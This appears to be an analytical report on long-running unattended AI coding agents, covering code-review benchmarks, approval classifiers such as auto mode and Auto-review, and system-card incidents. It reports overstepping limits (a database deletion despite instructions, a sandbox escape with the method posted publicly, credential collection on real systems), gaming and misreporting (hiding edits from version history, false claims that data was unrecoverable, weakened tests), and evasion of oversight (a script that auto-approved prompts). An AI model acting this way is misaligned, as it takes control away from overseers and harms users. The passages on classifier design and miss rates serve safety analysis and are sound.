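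If checking and other human work slow the release of software, a large increase in coding should lead to a smaller increase in finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. People who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. It also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

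Demirer and colleagues conclude that human work is a bottleneck because more AI output cannot easily replace it. That work includes deciding what to build and preparing a launch as well as review, and their results do not show how much of the gap review explains. Releases may also contain more than they used to. The study does not cover software that companies build for internal use, where long-running agents may be more valuable.

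### How much tests and AI reviewers can catch

Companies can check code without having a person read every line. An agent can write and run tests, and a second AI model can review the result for a few cents. This is the best answer to the calculation about 11,000 lines, and the evidence for it improved considerably during 2026.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from bugs that people had found and fixed in 98 open-source projects. They gave AI reviewers the change that had introduced each bug and checked whether the bug appeared among the reviewer's five most serious findings. The best detection rate rose in five months from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging the code. Those bugs had got past whatever review the original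 change received, so the AI reviewer could have added protection beyond that review.

The reviewers did worse on the kind of work that a day-long run produces. They missed more bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed different kinds of files, and they struggled with bugs that required understanding distant parts of the project. The median change in the open-source benchmark was 189 lines, so an 11,000-line change would be 58 times as large. Performance also fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code. Yang and colleagues attribute part of this drop to bugs that required more knowledge of the project, as many bugs in real companies' code presumably do.

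Other benchmarks give very different rates. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), eight AI reviewers found between 32.5% and 78.1% of 265 known security flaws. Together they found all but 23. A company could therefore catch more flaws by using several reviewers, but it would also have more false alarms to check. The strongest reviewer in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found only about a third of known defects. The benchmarks use different bugs, models and scoring rules, so none of these numbers is a general success rate for AI review. But on each benchmark, even the best reviewer missed more than a fifth of the known bugs.

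Tests have a similar weakness, because code can pass them and still be wrong. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, studied patches from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses software projects' tests to check agents' fixes for real bugs. A stricter set of tests rejected 18.6% of the patches that had passed. The researchers then had Claude models review 90 patches that had passed the original tests. The researchers classified 55 of these patches as wrong and 35 as correct. At the highest effort they tried, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the wrong patches and rejected 2 of the correct ones.

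That 45% error rate may overstate the reviewer's mistakes. A Claude model judged that, for 32 of the wrong patches, the bug report may not have asked for the behavior that the stricter test checked, so accepting some of them could have been reasonable. No person checked that judgment. The reviewer was still useful and cost about 12 cents per patch. If one in six incoming patches were wrong, only 8.8% of those it accepted would be wrong. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the settings they tried is a strong gate.

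Developers may also prefer a reviewer that makes few comments. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that OpenAI's reviewer would miss more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore tools that waste their time. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. In a test on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of those in human-written code than of those in Codex's code. This is consistent with the concern that a model overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, although the two sets of bugs may have differed in difficulty. Trębacz and colleagues warned that teams could come to treat a clean AI review as a guarantee of safety.

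The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its AI reviewer, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This suggests few false alarms, but it does not show how many bugs the reviewer missed. The tool's findings do not approve or block a pull request, so people still make the final decision.

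AI reviews do not necessarily save human reviewers time. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and took just as long. The experts tended to look at the places the AI reviews pointed out.

A team with an 11,000-line change could run the tests, use two or three AI reviewers and have a person read only the riskiest tenth. Reading that tenth at 200 to 400 lines an hour would take 2.75 to 5.5 hours, which is manageable in a day. The plan depends on someone knowing which tenth is risky. An engineer who knows the project can usually identify the code that handles payments or passwords, but a novice might have to ask the agent. Reviewing the design before the run starts and having the agent deliver its work in smaller pieces would both help with this.

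### Damage that a later review cannot undo

A code review the next morning, however thorough, comes too late to prevent mistakes that affect things outside the code, such as sending an email or deleting a database. The reviewer may not even learn about them, because a list of changed lines shows only changes to the code.

A long run gives the agent many chances to make such a mistake. Suppose that an agent takes 3,000 actions, about as many as Sonnet 4.5 took in rebuilding a web app, and that each has an independent 0.1% chance of being a harmful choice nobody asked for. The probability of at least one is

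1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95

The 0.1% rate is assumed for illustration. At 0.01%, the probability of at least one mistake would be about 26%. Mistakes also tend to cluster, for example when an agent misunderstands its task and repeatedly acts on the misunderstanding, so a run without mistakes is more likely than the formula suggests. In addition, most actions only read files or run tests. If only 300 of the 3,000 actions could do harm, the probability of at least one harmful mistake at the 0.1% rate would also be about 26%.

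In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted a live database. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but a rollback worked when Lemkin tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

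Lemkin was working with the agent at the time, not leaving it to run overnight, and his presence did not prevent the deletion. The rollback restored the data, which reading the agent's code afterwards would not have done. Separate databases would have kept the agent away from the live data.

Sandboxes also reduce the number of actions that can do lasting harm. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI feature in which a second agent, in place of the user, approves or refuses actions that cross the sandbox's boundary. Unlike a review the next morning, this check can stop a deletion before it happens.

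## Unattended modes and system cards in 2026

In 2025, customers who wanted to run Claude Code unattended had to switch off its approval prompts or approve commands in advance. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made unattended work a supported feature. An automated check can now answer the approval prompts, a schedule can start a run, and a stated goal can keep the agent working after it would normally stop.

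### Auto mode and Auto-review

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that with the default settings at the time, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away", because Claude kept asking for permission.

In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, takes over most of these decisions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set, then lets Claude read files and edit those in the working directory, with a few exceptions. Most other actions, such as shell commands and network requests, go to the classifier. By default, it blocks many actions, including production deployments and mass deletion of cloud storage.

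Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the first version. The classifier's fast first stage leans towards blocking and gives only a yes or no. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action before deciding. The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the results of the calls. Claude's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. Vague requests don't count as permission, so "clean up old branches" does not authorize Claude to delete branches on a shared server.

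When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the first version, Claude Code ended the run if there was no user to ask. According to Anthropic's documentation, it now refuses the action and lets Claude keep working.

Auto mode also makes check-ins less likely, because it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions unless the user's instructions rely on them. As a result, Claude will presumably choose between approaches on its own more often.

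Users can set limits in the conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will enforce them. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time it checks an action, so a limit can be lost if compaction removes the message that stated it. Anthropic advises writing a permanent rule instead, which is worth doing for a long run.

OpenAI's counterpart, Auto-review, came out in April and reviews only requests to act outside Codex's sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. Unlike the current Claude Code, Codex ends the run after repeated refusals.

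### Runs that start or continue by themselves

Anthropic's Routines, since renamed scheduled tasks, can start without anyone present. The user saves a prompt and selects the code repositories and connected services that Claude may use. Claude Code then runs the prompt in the cloud on a schedule, when another program requests it, or after an event on GitHub. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives the example of a routine that starts at 2 a.m. every night, picks the top bug, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request.

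Anthropic originally documented these runs as having no approval prompts. They now normally start in auto mode, and Anthropic writes that a run with too many blocked actions waits until someone answers. Waiting is safer than continuing, but a run that gets stuck shortly after 2 a.m. may sit idle until morning. The saved prompt can't count as the user's consent to a blocked action.

Users exercise most of their control before the run. Anthropic tells them to limit repositories, network access and connected services to what the task needs. But by default, a new task includes every service the user has connected, and Claude can read from and write to them. Afterward, the task's history lists each run as succeeded, failed or cancelled. "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without a reported failure, so Anthropic tells users to read the transcript to check whether Claude did the work.

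Both companies also offer a /goal command that keeps the agent working until a condition is met, such as every test passing. Codex gained it on April 30 (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). The companies use different methods to decide when the work is done.

When a user sets a goal in Claude Code, a small, fast model checks the conversation each time Claude would normally hand back control. If the goal's condition is not yet met, Claude continues. According to Anthropic, the run ends when this model judges the condition met or impossible, when an error occurs that only the user can fix, or when the user clears the goal. The user can also include a limit, such as stopping after 20 rounds. Setting a goal does not change the approval settings, so Anthropic recommends combining it with auto mode for unattended work.

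The evaluator cannot open files or run commands. If Claude weakened a test and then reported that it passed, the evaluator could detect the change only if it was clear from the conversation. Anthropic suggests adding constraints to the goal, such as requiring that no other test file change. This should help, but the evaluator still relies on what Claude has shown it.

In Codex, the model doing the work also judges whether it is complete. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* explains that Codex may mark a Goal complete only after comparing the objective with evidence such as changed files and test results. Codex can inspect that evidence directly, but in Anthropic's experiments with long runs, agents tended to praise their own work. A Goal also stops when the user pauses or clears it, when it uses up its budget, or when Codex needs information only the user has. If the budget runs out, Codex should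 summarize its progress and not call the job complete.

### Whether people read approval prompts

The developers defend automated approval partly by arguing that people pay little attention to approval prompts. In its account of how it built auto mode, Anthropic says that users accept 93% of the prompts. By August, when the company announced that auto mode would become the default on most individual and team plans, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

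A high approval rate alone does not show that people approve requests carelessly. If 97% of requests are harmless, an attentive person would approve 97% of them. OpenAI's Auto-review approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, and Trębacz and colleagues present this as evidence of convenience rather than carelessness. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, while they have little reason to reject a request to run the tests.

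Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with their growing tired of the prompts. Requiring the testers' approval in addition to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands.

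The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. A programmer whose company's database is at stake probably reads more carefully, so 13.6% is likely too low for real users. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to them, since long sessions also produce many prompts in real work.

People also respond to frequent prompts by weakening their settings. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and many were broad enough to allow almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had approved every command beginning with "python". For these people, auto mode or Auto-review adds protection.

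The automated reviewers make mistakes too. In Anthropic's early tests, the full classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone dangerously beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review missed 9.7% of such actions, but the cases were synthetic, so the rates are not comparable.

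At a 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks, a long run of 5,000 tool calls would have about 20 of them, enough to make an interactive session stop and wait for the user. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer, Gusto, found at least one block in roughly 10% of its sessions. Anthropic regards this as evidence that the classifier is doing useful work, but false alarms could account for the figure, because at that 0.4% rate a session of only 26 tool calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block.

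Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June that its safety monitoring had flagged. An action the user hadn't explicitly requested caused serious harm, such as the deletion of data from a production database, in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users may choose manual approval for riskier work, and the sample includes only flagged sessions, so the figures don't show which mode causes more harm overall.

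Prompt injection appears to be less of a problem. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, compared with 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without any extra safeguards, so the models themselves account for most of the resistance. Apollo Research separately inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and an improved version of the classifier missed 7% of the attacks.

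Vaughan (2026) argues in *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* that the longer an agent runs unsupervised, the harder it is to check what it did. Automated approval doesn't solve this, because it judges whether an action is safe and authorized, and a safe edit can still introduce a bug. In *Codex Goal Mode Changes the Job From Prompting to Contract Writing*, gptcodex adds that someone who doesn't code may receive a patch they cannot judge. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

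The evidence supports automating the routine approvals that people tend to click through, but it gives little reason to stop requiring a person to approve plans, deployments or deletions. Claude Code users can do both by keeping prompts for particular actions while auto mode is on.

### Reckless actions in the Mythos Preview card

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It gave the model only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity. In the card, Anthropic calls the model its best-aligned by a significant margin, but writes that the model probably carries more alignment-related risk than any the company had released before.

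Anthropic explains this by comparing the model to a skilled mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients on more dangerous climbs. Similarly, a more capable model can do more damage when something goes wrong, and its methods are often harder for an ordinary user to follow. People can also productively give it more autonomy and access, which creates "a natural incentive for users to oversee them less closely". Anthropic had already seen this among its own staff, who often used the model with less human interaction than earlier models.

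The worst incidents involved earlier versions of the model. A researcher asked one to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped similar jobs for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful. In a test, a simulated user told the model to escape a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

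Two other cases show how an agent can evade human supervision. In one, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the project's version history, which someone reviewing the work the next morning would normally depend on. In the other, the model started a second agent with approval prompts turned on and wrote a script that pressed the approval key when a prompt appeared, so no person approved the second agent's actions.

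Such behavior was rare. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions. Its monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's responses, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. But long runs contain many responses, which makes at least one attempt more likely. The attempts cluster where the model lacks access it needs or something in its environment is broken, so most runs would have none, while a run with one of these problems might have several. Many of the attempts failed.

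The clearest theme in staff feedback on the final version was that the model sometimes kept attempting a task despite obstacles that should have made it wait for a person. This is milder than the incidents above, but it may matter more for overnight work, where the agent can easily meet an obstacle while everyone is asleep.

Anthropic spent 24 hours testing an early version for alignment problems before allowing wide internal use, but the most concerning actions emerged only later, in monitored use. One reason is that long sessions on networked computers, the conditions of many unattended runs, are hard to imitate in automated tests.

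Anthropic urged its partners not to use Mythos Preview where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm. It expected auto mode to reduce the risk substantially but not eliminate it. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, agrees that users still have to be careful, and expects people to give more capable models more important tasks and supervise them less actively. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that the model's greater capability also makes monitoring and evaluation harder.

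### Other cards and the September incidents

Anthropic had reported milder versions of this behavior before. The February card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a section on "overly agentic actions". In its account of building auto mode, the company cites the same pattern in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 and lists internal examples. In one, Claude uploaded an engineer's access token to a company computing cluster. In another, it tried to change the structure of a production database.

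Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse in alignment tests than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that it recognized these actions as transgressive while taking them, which suggests that better instructions alone may not prevent them. Anthropic then found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

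OpenAI calls the closest equivalent "overeagerness". Its tests of Auto-review measure how well the reviewer catches unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations, not how often Codex attempts such actions. OpenAI's 2025 test of destructive actions, by contrast, measured the coding model itself.

In September, Anthropic assessed incidents in which a misconfiguration had connected cybersecurity tests to the internet and Claude models had reached real outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic found that they discounted evidence that the systems were real.

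### What the developers still ask people to check

Most of Anthropic's 2026 documents combine automated checks with some human review, while OpenAI's pages on Goals and Auto-review rely more heavily on automation.

| Developer | Document | What people should do | What automated checks do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Auto mode announcement | Review actions in high-stakes production changes | Approve or block most other actions |
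| Anthropic | Permission modes documentation | Review sensitive operations | Approve or block actions, including merges that no person approved |
| Anthropic | Scheduled tasks documentation | Limit access beforehand and read the transcript afterward | Approve or block actions during the run |
| Anthropic | /goal documentation | Write a condition that Claude can demonstrate | Judge whether the work is done |
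| Anthropic | Mythos Preview card | Avoid unmonitored use where serious harm is possible | Reduce the remaining risk |
| OpenAI | Guide to following a goal | Define the finish line and how to prove it | Decide when to stop |
| OpenAI | Guide to using Goals | Write and tighten the Goal | Compare the result with the evidence |
| OpenAI | Auto-review documentation | Maintain a good sandbox and monitoring | Rule on actions outside the sandbox |

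In one of its two guides to Goals, OpenAI writes that a Goal is "not background autonomy without boundaries". In the other, *Follow a goal*, it tells users to think of the same command as "a background task you don't need to monitor" and says that Codex can work for many hours without a check-in. In 2025, OpenAI had called review increasingly important as tasks grew longer. The two positions are compatible if a person reads the code afterward, but OpenAI doesn't tell users to do so in either guide. A user who starts a ten-hour job from these instructions could reasonably assume that passing tests are enough.

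Anthropic's examples give people a larger role. Nuro, a customer, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has finished pull requests to review by morning. The classifier supports this human review by blocking Claude from approving its own pull requests.

Claude can still bypass that review by pushing its changes to the main branch without a pull request. Anthropic listed this among the actions that the first version of auto mode blocked by default. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode allows these pushes unless they break another rule, such as the one against leaking secrets. A company that wants a person to read the code first has to protect the main branch on GitHub or add a rule that makes Claude Code ask before every push.

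## What the developers stand to gain from longer runs

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Mike Krieger, then its chief product officer, told Reuters that models had to be able to work autonomously and coherently for hours for AI to affect productivity as much as he expected. He was talking about the economy as a whole, but a company that charges by the amount of work its models do can expect to receive some of that benefit.

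Anthropic has since described its business in much more detail in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 for its sale of shares to the public. The prospectus makes the case for autonomous agents and also lists their dangers, because it has to both persuade investors to buy and warn them of what could go wrong.

### How Anthropic describes autonomous work to investors

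Anthropic calls its agents Virtual Collaborators, meaning AI systems that work alongside people on complex jobs with many steps. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the descriptions of two of them. Claude Code plans, writes, tests and debugs software. Claude Cowork, a similar agent for office work, reads files and operates applications, "executing multi-step workflows" on its own.

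According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint, Anthropic effectively put its potential market at $40 trillion, though it did not name a figure for that market. The $40 trillion is its estimate of the value of all the work knowledge workers did worldwide in 2025. That is about a third of the world economy. It includes work that no model can do yet, and customers will pay for an agent only if it costs less than a person. Still, 1% of it would be $400 billion, about twelve times Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

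The size of this market depends on how much supervision agents need. If a programmer has to watch an agent all day, the programmer may work faster, but the employer still pays a full day's wages. An agent that works alone overnight can do work the employer would otherwise have hired someone to do. This link between autonomy and the $40 trillion is an inference, but it fits what Krieger said in 2025.

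In a video for Anthropic's share sale, transcribed by Willison (2026), co-founder Tom Brown also told investors that Claude Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days "with basically no human intervention". Similar jobs had previously taken dozens of engineers months. The job had obvious business value, and three days is more than twice the thirty hours Anthropic advertised for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But "basically" leaves it unclear how much people intervened, as does "occasional guidance" in Rakuten's seven-hour run.

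### Revenue that grows with use

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from about $1.2 billion a year earlier. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives $33 billion for the first nine months, an increase of 1,206%. The Indian Express (2026) reports that around 80% of the first-half revenue came from customers who pay by how much they use Claude. Most of the rest presumably came from subscriptions.

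The prospectus also gives a net revenue retention rate of about 900%. The rate compares what a group of customers spent in one quarter with what the same group, including those who left, spent a year later. A group that spent $100 in the summer of 2025 spent about $900 in the summer of 2026. Snowflake, a data company that also charges by use, reported about 150% when it went public, according to Protos' *Anthropic outranks most IPOs in history* (2026).

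The definition makes the number look better in two ways. Anthropic counts any customer that spent at least $1 in the earlier quarter, so a large company that only tried Claude in 2025 and fully adopted it in 2026 contributes an enormous increase. Anthropic also leaves out subscribers to its Pro and Max plans. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that fixed-price subscriptions do not show the growth and decline in spending the measure is meant to capture. That explanation is reasonable, but Protos points out that the exclusion means outsiders may never learn how many of those subscribers leave.

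Longer runs could account for some of the 900%, but customers also spend more when they give Claude to more employees, run several agents at once or switch to a more expensive model. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* attributes the growth in usage to customers deploying more agents to complete more steps and consumers using more tokens per task. Data from ordinary use also suggest that factors other than longer runs contributed, since the typical turn stayed under about a minute while revenue multiplied.

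Anthropic also has an incentive to keep overall usage high because it has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing over the next seven to ten years, largely whether or not it uses the capacity. Its customers can cut their spending long before those commitments end. Overnight runs would help use computers that would otherwise be idle, although they are less useful to Anthropic when capacity is short.

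Models released in the six months to September 30 brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue from July through September. A company that relies this heavily on new models has to give customers a reason to try each one, and a record running time is easy to understand and to put in a headline.

### What thirty hours of work costs the customer

Developers usually charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Sonnet 4.5 cost $15 per million output tokens at launch. If a model writes 50 tokens a second without pausing, thirty hours of work produces

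30 × 3,600 × 50 = 5.4 million tokens

The same calculation for other lengths gives these charges for output:

| | 45 seconds | 7 hours | 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 2,250 | 1.26 million | 5.4 million |
| Cost at $15 per million | 3 cents | $19 | $81 |

The thirty-hour run brings in 2,400 times as much revenue as a typical turn. It costs more than the average monthly spending of Claude Enterprise users who do not write code, which Rijo puts at under $75.

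Real bills could be lower or higher. An agent writes nothing while it waits for tests, so if tools take up 60% of the time, as they did in the daily work that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the output charge falls to about $32. But the model also rereads the session's history before every step, and customers pay for that too. Anthropic charged 30 cents per million tokens for text that Sonnet 4.5 had recently read and stored. An agent that took 10,000 steps with an average history of 100,000 tokens would read a billion tokens, adding $300.

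Thirty hours of a programmer's work at $100 an hour would cost $3,000, compared with a few hundred dollars for the agent. If the agent succeeds, both the customer and the agent's developer gain considerably. Anthropic calls this "pay-for-intelligence" pricing, but the customer pays for the number of tokens the model processes, even if the code doesn't work.

In the short term, Anthropic earns more when an agent takes a roundabout route to the same result, but there is little sign that it tries to profit from this. In its prospectus, it tells investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A cut of that size reduces revenue unless customers run about 67% more tasks. Anthropic seems to be betting that they will, which gives it a reason to want customers to delegate more work, but no particular reason to want each job to take longer.

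### When long runs cost the developer money

Subscriptions reverse the incentive. In 2025, Anthropic's most expensive individual plan cost $200 a month. A subscriber who kept one agent writing 50 tokens a second all month would generate about 130 million tokens, worth $1,944 at Sonnet 4.5's list price. Even ignoring the cost of input, Anthropic would lose money on this subscriber unless it could supply the tokens for about a tenth of that price.

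Anthropic ran into this problem two months after advertising the seven-hour run. In July 2025, it announced weekly limits for subscribers, to begin on August 28. It said some people had been running Claude Code in the background 24 hours a day, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan. It also blamed people who shared accounts or resold access. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

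The extreme user would not have needed many agents. Opus 4 cost $75 per million output tokens, so two agents writing nonstop for a month would have produced about $19,000 of output.

Anthropic said most subscribers on the $200 plan could expect 24 to 40 hours of Opus 4 a week under the new limits, enough for three to five runs as long as Rakuten's. The allowance for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was 240 to 480 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week, so a subscriber could still run one agent around the clock or several at once. Subscribers who wanted more could pay the usual price per token.

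Anthropic promoted long runs as a sign of what its models could do, then limited the subscribers who relied on them most, because it was paying for the extra hours. A month after the limits took effect, it advertised runs of more than thirty hours for Sonnet 4.5. Promoting long runs while limiting subscribers makes commercial sense if long runs attract customers and the heaviest users then pay by the token. Morningstar's analyst expects subscriptions to disappear as customers increasingly ask Claude to do many things for them.

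OpenAI's early Codex business depended even more on subscriptions. When it launched GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, it sold the model through ChatGPT plans and promised later access for customers who pay by the token. It did the same with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said its cheaper Plus plan would cover a few focused coding sessions a week, while Pro could support a full workweek across several projects. Business customers could buy credits to go beyond their limits, and Enterprise customers drew on a shared pool of credits.

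On the day OpenAI advertised seven hours of independent work, a seven-hour run by a Plus subscriber brought in no extra money. OpenAI gained only if the subscriber upgraded, bought credits or would otherwise have left for a competitor. GPT-5-Codex also suited subscriptions because it used far fewer tokens than GPT-5 on the easiest requests, which saved OpenAI money on the short turns that make up most ordinary use. OpenAI presented this as a benefit to users, who get faster answers, and it may have had both reasons.

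### Gains from the developers' own use

Anthropic and OpenAI also use agents to build their own products, so they can benefit from longer runs without selling them. Rai (2026), in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from an amended prospectus that the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at list prices, first exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026. The value of this use rose more than 250-fold between January and September. Anthropic tells investors that each version of Claude helps to build the next, and that this strengthens the company's lead.

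thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this as the core of the business plan and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. At OpenAI, spending on agents rose to roughly $600 a day for the median researcher by late August, according to a company chart that Willison describes. List prices overstate what these tokens cost the developers to produce. Even so, a developer that expects agents to speed up its research has reason to make them more autonomous even if customers never ask for it.

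*How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a 2026 paper by company researchers Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, reports that by August Anthropic's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and concludes that human attention has become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff have started building tools to monitor the agents instead.

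A longer run is worth less to a buyer whose staff cannot keep up with checking the output. A developer that wants to sell more hours of agent work also has to make the output easier to check or persuade the customer that checking is unnecessary. Anthropic's automated code reviewer is an attempt to make checking easier.

### The warnings in the prospectus

The first of the 88 risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus concerns autonomy. The company warns that its models have behaved in unintended or misaligned ways and may do so again, including by taking "harmful actions that no user or third party directed". Elsewhere, it warns that models could resist being shut down, hide information or behave in ways "resembling blackmail", according to Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic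 AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company lists a high degree of autonomy among the factors that could make AI an existential risk.

These warnings concern the same quality that Anthropic is selling:

| | Sales case | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without instructions | Agents carry out many steps on their own | Models may take harmful actions that nobody directed |
| New models | Recent releases bring in most of the revenue | Some abilities may come to light only after release |
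| Using Claude to build Claude | Each version speeds up work on the next | Faster progress could be a considerable safety risk |
| Size of the opportunity | Knowledge work worth $40 trillion | Damages could be too large to insure |

One warning in the prospectus describes how four Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises that lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic assessed these incidents in September. One early model gained administrator access, collected passwords and other credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were deliberately evading oversight.

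The longest exercise was slightly longer than the advertised run of Sonnet 4.5. The models were doing security tests rather than ordinary programming, and the length of the exercises did not cause the break-ins. But the models kept working on the wrong systems, and a customer benefits from an agent's persistence over many hours only if it is working on the right one.

A list of risk factors is weak evidence of how much a company worries about each risk. Companies must disclose important risks, and they have a legal reason to list as many as possible, because investors find it harder to sue over a danger they were told about. thezvi thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in its prospectus, to sound like a normal company. Many newspapers found it alarming. Both reactions are understandable, since Anthropic mentions catastrophe but treats most problems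 with its models' behavior as ordinary technical ones.

After the incidents, Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training exercises. It also delayed the first training of a new advanced model by more than a month, although that was to protect its technology from theft and was unrelated to unattended work. The company tells investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors that do less, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

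### Commercial reasons for restraint

Long agent runs can be expensive for customers who pay by the token. In June 2026, on the day Anthropic announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called companies' concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports this remark alongside a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says some organizations have already cut back on Claude Code because of the bills.

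These customers want an agent to stop when it is getting nowhere. An agent that spends six hours on a problem it could have settled with one question wastes the customer's time and money. Competition makes this waste harder to ignore. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Opus 5.5. Lower prices make long runs more affordable, but a Morningstar analyst quoted there argues that even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending if usage kept growing at its current rate.

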